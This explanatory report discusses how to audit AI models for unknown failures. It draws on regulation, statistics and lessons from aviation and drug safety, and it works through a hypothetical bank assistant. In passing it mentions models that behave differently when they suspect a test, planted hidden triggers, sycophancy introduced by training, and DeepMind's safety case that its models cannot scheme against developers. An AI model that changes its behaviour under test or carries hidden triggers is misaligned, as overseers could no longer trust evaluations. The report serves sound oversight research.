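Companies may have acted on some of the 86 per cent of warnings they appear to have ignored. A developer may fix a flaw quietly, fix it without naming the outside group, or have found it already. But even if half of the 154 findings had led to unreported fixes, 77 of the 179 would have led to none. Outsiders can't tell which findings led to fixes, so they can't learn whether their work prevented any harm or whether a flaw still needs testing.

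Governments rarely compelled a response either. The Belfer Center researchers found that 40 of the 211 findings had some uptake in policy, but only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking repairs, modelled on oversight in fields such as medicine, transport and finance. Bogen has seen companies find the results of an assessment interesting and then carry on as before, and recommends deciding the consequences before an assessment begins.

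Much of this criticism comes from a small group of researchers. Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 argument for white-box access, is also an author of the Belfer study, the GovAI paper and the audit-card proposal. Their agreement therefore provides less independent confirmation than the number of papers might suggest, though this is no reason to reject the findings.

### What the rules require

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to requiring a search for unknown behaviour. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models that may pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety or society. Signatories agree to include open-ended testing in their evaluations to find unexpected behaviours, emergent properties and the limits of a model's capabilities.

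They also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for an evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could matter a lot if auditors are as scarce as Chiodo believes.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to use any. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so wrong advice about loan appeals would almost certainly not qualify.

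SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. That period doesn't begin while the failure is in a transcript nobody has read. One failure at Anthropic stayed in an unread transcript for seven months.

In the United States, the nearest deadline comes from a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors may have to apply, are not due until a month later, on 31 January 2027. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its pilot as part of fulfilling the accord.

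Neither the European code nor the California law specifies how thoroughly developers must search for unknown behaviour. The code requires open-ended testing but doesn't specify how many conversations to run or what miss rate is acceptable. The accord sets deadlines for companies to have an auditor, but no standard for how thorough the auditor must be. One developer could run a few hundred conversations while another spent months testing with full access to its training records, and both could report that they had tested for unexpected behaviour and found nothing serious.

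## What a systematic auditing method would have to achieve

A rule that required developers to search systematically for unknown behaviour would first have to define "systematic". Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the definition can't require exhaustive testing. A workable definition is a procedure that other people can repeat, with a stated scope and a measured rate of misses. Medical screening tests meet this standard because doctors know roughly how many cases they miss. A skilled red team might find more flaws than a systematic procedure would, but its search wouldn't qualify if it kept no record of what it tried.

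### From test results to behaviour in use

Kaur sets three conditions for inferring how a model behaves in use from how it behaves in a test. One is that the test must have enough trials to separate a real effect from chance. How many it needs depends on what the auditor wants to claim. If a model fails once in 100 prompts, 299 independent prompts give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. But the auditor needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new model fails half as often. A 500-prompt benchmark can therefore be large enough to rule out a one-in-100 failure rate but far too small to rank two models.

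The test prompts must also represent real use. Kaur compared the wording of two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with that of 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a scale where 0 means no words in common, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to check the benchmarks against, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging them.

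Finally, a pass has to be evidence of how the model behaves beyond the test items. An auditor can check this by rewording and translating the prompts, and by trying kinds of attack that the developer has not seen. A pass on one wording is weak evidence, because substituting a few near-synonyms made a harmful answer to the question about xenophobic attitudes far more likely.

This last condition matters less if the audit uses a random sample of real traffic, at least until customers start asking about new things or attackers adapt to the model.

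### Further requirements for open-ended output

These conditions assume that the auditor already has a behaviour to count and can count it accurately. Open-ended output creates five more requirements.

| Requirement | Measurement that would show it |
|---|---|
| The audit finds behaviours nobody specified | Share of the failures discovered later that the audit had already reported |
| Its miss rate is known | Share of planted flaws that the auditors miss, with clean models mixed in to count false alarms |
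| Its results are stable | Spread of results when other testers and judges repeat the audit on the same model |
| It stays valid when the model suspects a test | Change in the failure rate when the same task looks more or less like a test |
| It is cheap enough to repeat at each checkpoint | Staff time, computing and elapsed time per audit, compared with the time between checkpoints |

Discovery is the hardest to score because there is no list of unspecified behaviours to check the audit against. Planted flaws are only a partial substitute, since somebody had to think of them. Natural failures discovered later are a better guide. Suppose that in the year after the bank releases its assistant, people discover 20 kinds of failure that the audited version already had, and the audit had reported eight of them, or 40 per cent. The bank would have to count separately any reported failures that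 it fixed before release, since customers could no longer encounter them. The bank would get this figure late, and it would omit failures still undiscovered, but over several releases it would show whether the method was improving.

An auditor needs many different flaws to measure a method's miss rate precisely. If the true rate is near 50 per cent, measuring it to within ten percentage points either way takes about 96 independent flaws. AuditBench has 56 models, but they cover only 14 behaviours.

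Stable results may vary between audits, but they should vary by less than the difference the auditor reports. In the Petri experiments on reward hacking, what the auditor had read could change a model's average score by more than four points, so a two-point gap between models tested by different auditors would be weak evidence that the models differ.

Cost conflicts with most of the other requirements, because covering more flaws and using more testers and judges takes time and money. Goyal and colleagues plot curves showing which combinations of access, data and computing power give an auditor the same accuracy, so that the auditor can choose the cheapest. Researchers can draw these curves only in a controlled setting where they already know the right answers, and a curve for one task may not apply to another. A developer could also run a short audit at every checkpoint and a full one before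 release, as long as it measured how often each type of audit missed flaws.

### The limit that software engineers met

Software engineers faced a similar problem decades ago. Civil aviation commonly requires that a critical system fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

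In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate that level of reliability by testing. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours before failing, which is about 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

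They also examined two shortcuts. The first was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one real program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required standard after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

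Alternatively, three teams could each write the program separately, and the system could use the majority output. If each version failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that confirming independence at the required level would take as much testing as the original problem. The same objection applies to an auditor who multiplies the error rates of several AI judges.

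Littlewood and Strigini asked what a perfect test record is worth to someone with no other information about the program. After t_0 hours without a failure, the probability of getting through the next t hours without one is

t_0 / (t_0 + t)

When t equals t_0, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion. This limit applies even to very long service records. When Rushby wrote *Explaining Certification*, the Airbus A320 family had flown about 100 million hours, and he noted that this record alone supports only a catastrophic failure rate of about one in 100 million hours.

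A good record with earlier products gives only limited confidence in the next one. If a company's method has succeeded on all n earlier products, an observer who started with no opinion of the method should put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that leaves a one-in-12 chance that the next product will fall short. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining this kind of evidence with testing gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

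Testing time is a smaller obstacle for language models than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that testing can work for a system that receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If such a system received one input a day in use and a tester could try ten a second, testing it to their standard would take about 1.3 years. An auditor can run thousands of copies of a chat assistant at once, and advice about loans doesn't have to meet an aviation standard.

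Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt was now about the test set-up and the "oracle", which decides whether each output is correct. In an audit of a chat assistant, the oracle is the judge that assesses the assistant's replies. More computing helps an auditor less than it helps an aircraft engineer, because checking whether a paragraph of advice is misleading is much harder than checking whether a program has calculated the right altitude.

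### What aviation and medicine rely on besides testing

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts in its current guidance (*AC 25.1309-1B*) that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or impractical. Manufacturers can instead use development assurance, a planned series of checks to find and correct errors in a system's requirements, design and construction. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes DO-178B, the software standard of the time, which set 66 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 28 for software whose failure would be minor. The objectives covered plans, reviews, tests and records that linked each requirement to the code, and people outside the development team had to carry out some of the checks.

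The FAA also requires fail-safe design. Designers must assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and make sure the failure is not catastrophic. They can do this with backups, isolation between systems, or crew warnings. Calculated probabilities support this work, but the FAA generally considers them insufficient on their own.

Rushby thought the approach worked rather well, but that nobody knew exactly how well or why. By 2011, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. This may be partly because the industry investigates every accident, changes slowly and has long experience. Where software had contributed to lesser incidents, the code had almost always met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed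 the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

Development assurance is hard to transfer to a language model, because engineers don't write its behaviour line by line, so there is no code to link to a requirement such as "never mislead a customer about appeals". Fail-safe design transfers more easily. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system to rely less on the software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which the lowest failure rate that could be assumed for safety-critical software was one in 10,000 demands, however good the software seemed.

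The bank could apply this idea by stating the right to appeal in every refusal letter. Suppose the bank can accept one customer in 100,000 losing that right through bad advice. Without that statement, the auditor would need about 300,000 clean test conversations to support the claim. If the letter corrects the mistake for 99 in 100 misadvised customers, the assistant can be wrong once in 1,000 conversations, and 3,000 clean tests are enough.

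Drug regulators also expect testing to miss some side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration has traditionally asked for at least two well-controlled trials before approval, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. But trials are too small to detect less common side effects, and may leave out the patients most at risk. *Predicting potential adverse events using safety data from marketed drugs* gives the example of carbamazepine, which can cause a severe skin reaction. Researchers identified a gene variant that greatly increases the risk only decades after the drug was approved.

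The regulator therefore keeps collecting evidence after approval. It received more than 1.8 million reports of adverse events in 2017. *Harnessing Real-World Evidence to Advance Cancer Research* describes a separate system, Sentinel, that draws on the insurance claims and health records of over 200 million patients. According to the same review, the main trials had not recorded 40 per cent of the potentially fatal drug reactions reported after the drugs went on sale.

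Regulators can also order further studies as a condition of approval, which matters most when they approve a drug early. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions, mostly new warnings, for two thirds of the cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. Half of the actions came more than two years after approval. A developer that replaces its model every ten weeks would retire each version long before such evidence arrived, so it would need much faster reporting and a way to tell which old findings still apply to the new version.

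### Competing proposals

Kaur argues that when a harm is too rare for any feasible test to rule out, researchers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Researchers disagree about which evidence deserves the most effort.

Some researchers favour improving behavioural search by using auditor agents and measuring how often they miss planted flaws. This approach examines the behaviour customers will encounter, needs no theory of how the network works, and produces transcripts that others can check. However, the measured miss rate is a reliable guide to natural flaws only to the extent that they resemble the planted ones, and the search can miss flaws in a model that behaves differently when tested.

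Evidence from a model's internals might reveal such a difference, because a behaviour that never appears in the tests could still leave traces in the network. Goyal and colleagues found internal access most useful for detecting lies and manipulated answers. But more access did not always help when their lie detectors were tested on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, and nobody has training examples of an unknown behaviour. Auditors also need to measure how often internal tools miss a behaviour before they can be reassured when those tools find nothing.

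Inspecting how a company trains its models can catch a problem at its source. An inspector who knew that OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training signals could have asked for a sycophancy test before the update went out. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". But it is hard to turn evidence of a good process into a numerical estimate of safety. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the software industry had gathered little hard evidence that its recommended practices worked. Methods for training language models have a much shorter history than those practices.

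Monitoring after release covers how people actually use the model, including uses that nobody imagined. It can also prevent some harm if it acts immediately. Rushby describes simple monitors that check an aircraft system's outputs against a safety requirement and signal other systems to ignore those outputs when they violate it. The bank could similarly block any answer about appeals that contradicts its approved text. Such a monitor enforces only written rules, so people discover other failures after they happen. That is acceptable when the model writes a clumsy poem, but not when it helps someone with a weapon.

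A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear regulators introduced the idea in 1965, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included it in their safety frameworks. The developer has to explain why each piece of evidence supports the conclusion, which helps a reviewer see, for example, that a claim about all customers depends on tests in English. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cautions that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, all of which current AI systems lack.

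A developer can also use a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety" and think AI developers risk it by building their arguments mainly around the moment of release. They cite Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who objects that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

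Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its models were unable to scheme against their developers. DeepMind identified several defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) replied that nobody could accept the remaining risk while those defeaters were unresolved. DeepMind also hadn't assessed how much confidence each claim needed. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording every defeater along with its severity and the reasons for dismissing it, and warns that developers can manipulate numerical confidence scores to look rigorous.

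Adding evidence to a safety case helps less if all of it has the same weakness. Kaur notes that if a model follows one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, a hundred different tests may reveal little more than that strategy. It is therefore most useful to add evidence that would fail for different reasons, such as training records and live monitoring alongside behavioural tests.

### An audit claim about one behaviour

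Developers rarely publish enough detail for readers to weigh a test result. In nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm rate with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials. The bank's auditor could do better with a claim like this one, in which all the figures are invented:

> We replayed 20,000 conversations about refused loans, one per customer, drawn at random from the bank's November traffic. Version 4 of the assistant answered each one once, with the settings and instructions it uses in the live service. Six answers wrongly denied the customer's right to appeal. We are at least 95 per cent confident that the rate of such answers in these kinds of conversations is no more than one in 1,300. This limit allows for wrong answers our judge missed, as it caught 180 of 200 known ones. People checked every answer it flagged. We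 also searched for unusual circumstances that trigger the behaviour and found none. In a trial of the same search, we missed the trigger in 12 of 40 copies of the assistant with a planted flaw, and reported a trigger in 1 of 20 copies with no planted flaw. Our claim does not cover other subjects, later versions or changed instructions.

The bound comes from three steps:

1. For a count of six, the standard upper limit at 97.5 per cent confidence is 13.06. Dividing by 20,000 gives a rate of detected failures of at most one in 1,531.
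2. The judge caught 90 per cent of the known wrong answers. With 200 examples, the lower limit at 97.5 per cent confidence is about 85 per cent.
3. Dividing the rate by 0.85 allows for the failures that the judge missed, and gives about one in 1,300.

Each limit has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most 5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the 200 known wrong answers are as easy to recognise as the assistant's own mistakes, and that the people who checked the flagged answers were right. To show that the result is stable, the auditor could have a second judge score the same answers and publish both counts.

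The search misses 30 per cent of planted triggers, with a 95 per cent interval from about 17 to 47. If the 30 per cent estimate is right, finding nothing cuts the odds of a hidden trigger to about a third of what they were. That is useful evidence, but it is far from enough to rule out a hidden trigger, and it is even weaker if real triggers are harder to find than planted ones.

The bank can test the claim after release by having the same judge and reviewers examine 20,000 randomly chosen conversations about refused loans from the assistant's first month in service. About six confirmed failures would suggest the replays predicted the live failure rate reasonably well. Forty would mean customers were asking different questions or the assistant was behaving differently in live use, and the bank would have to withdraw the claim.
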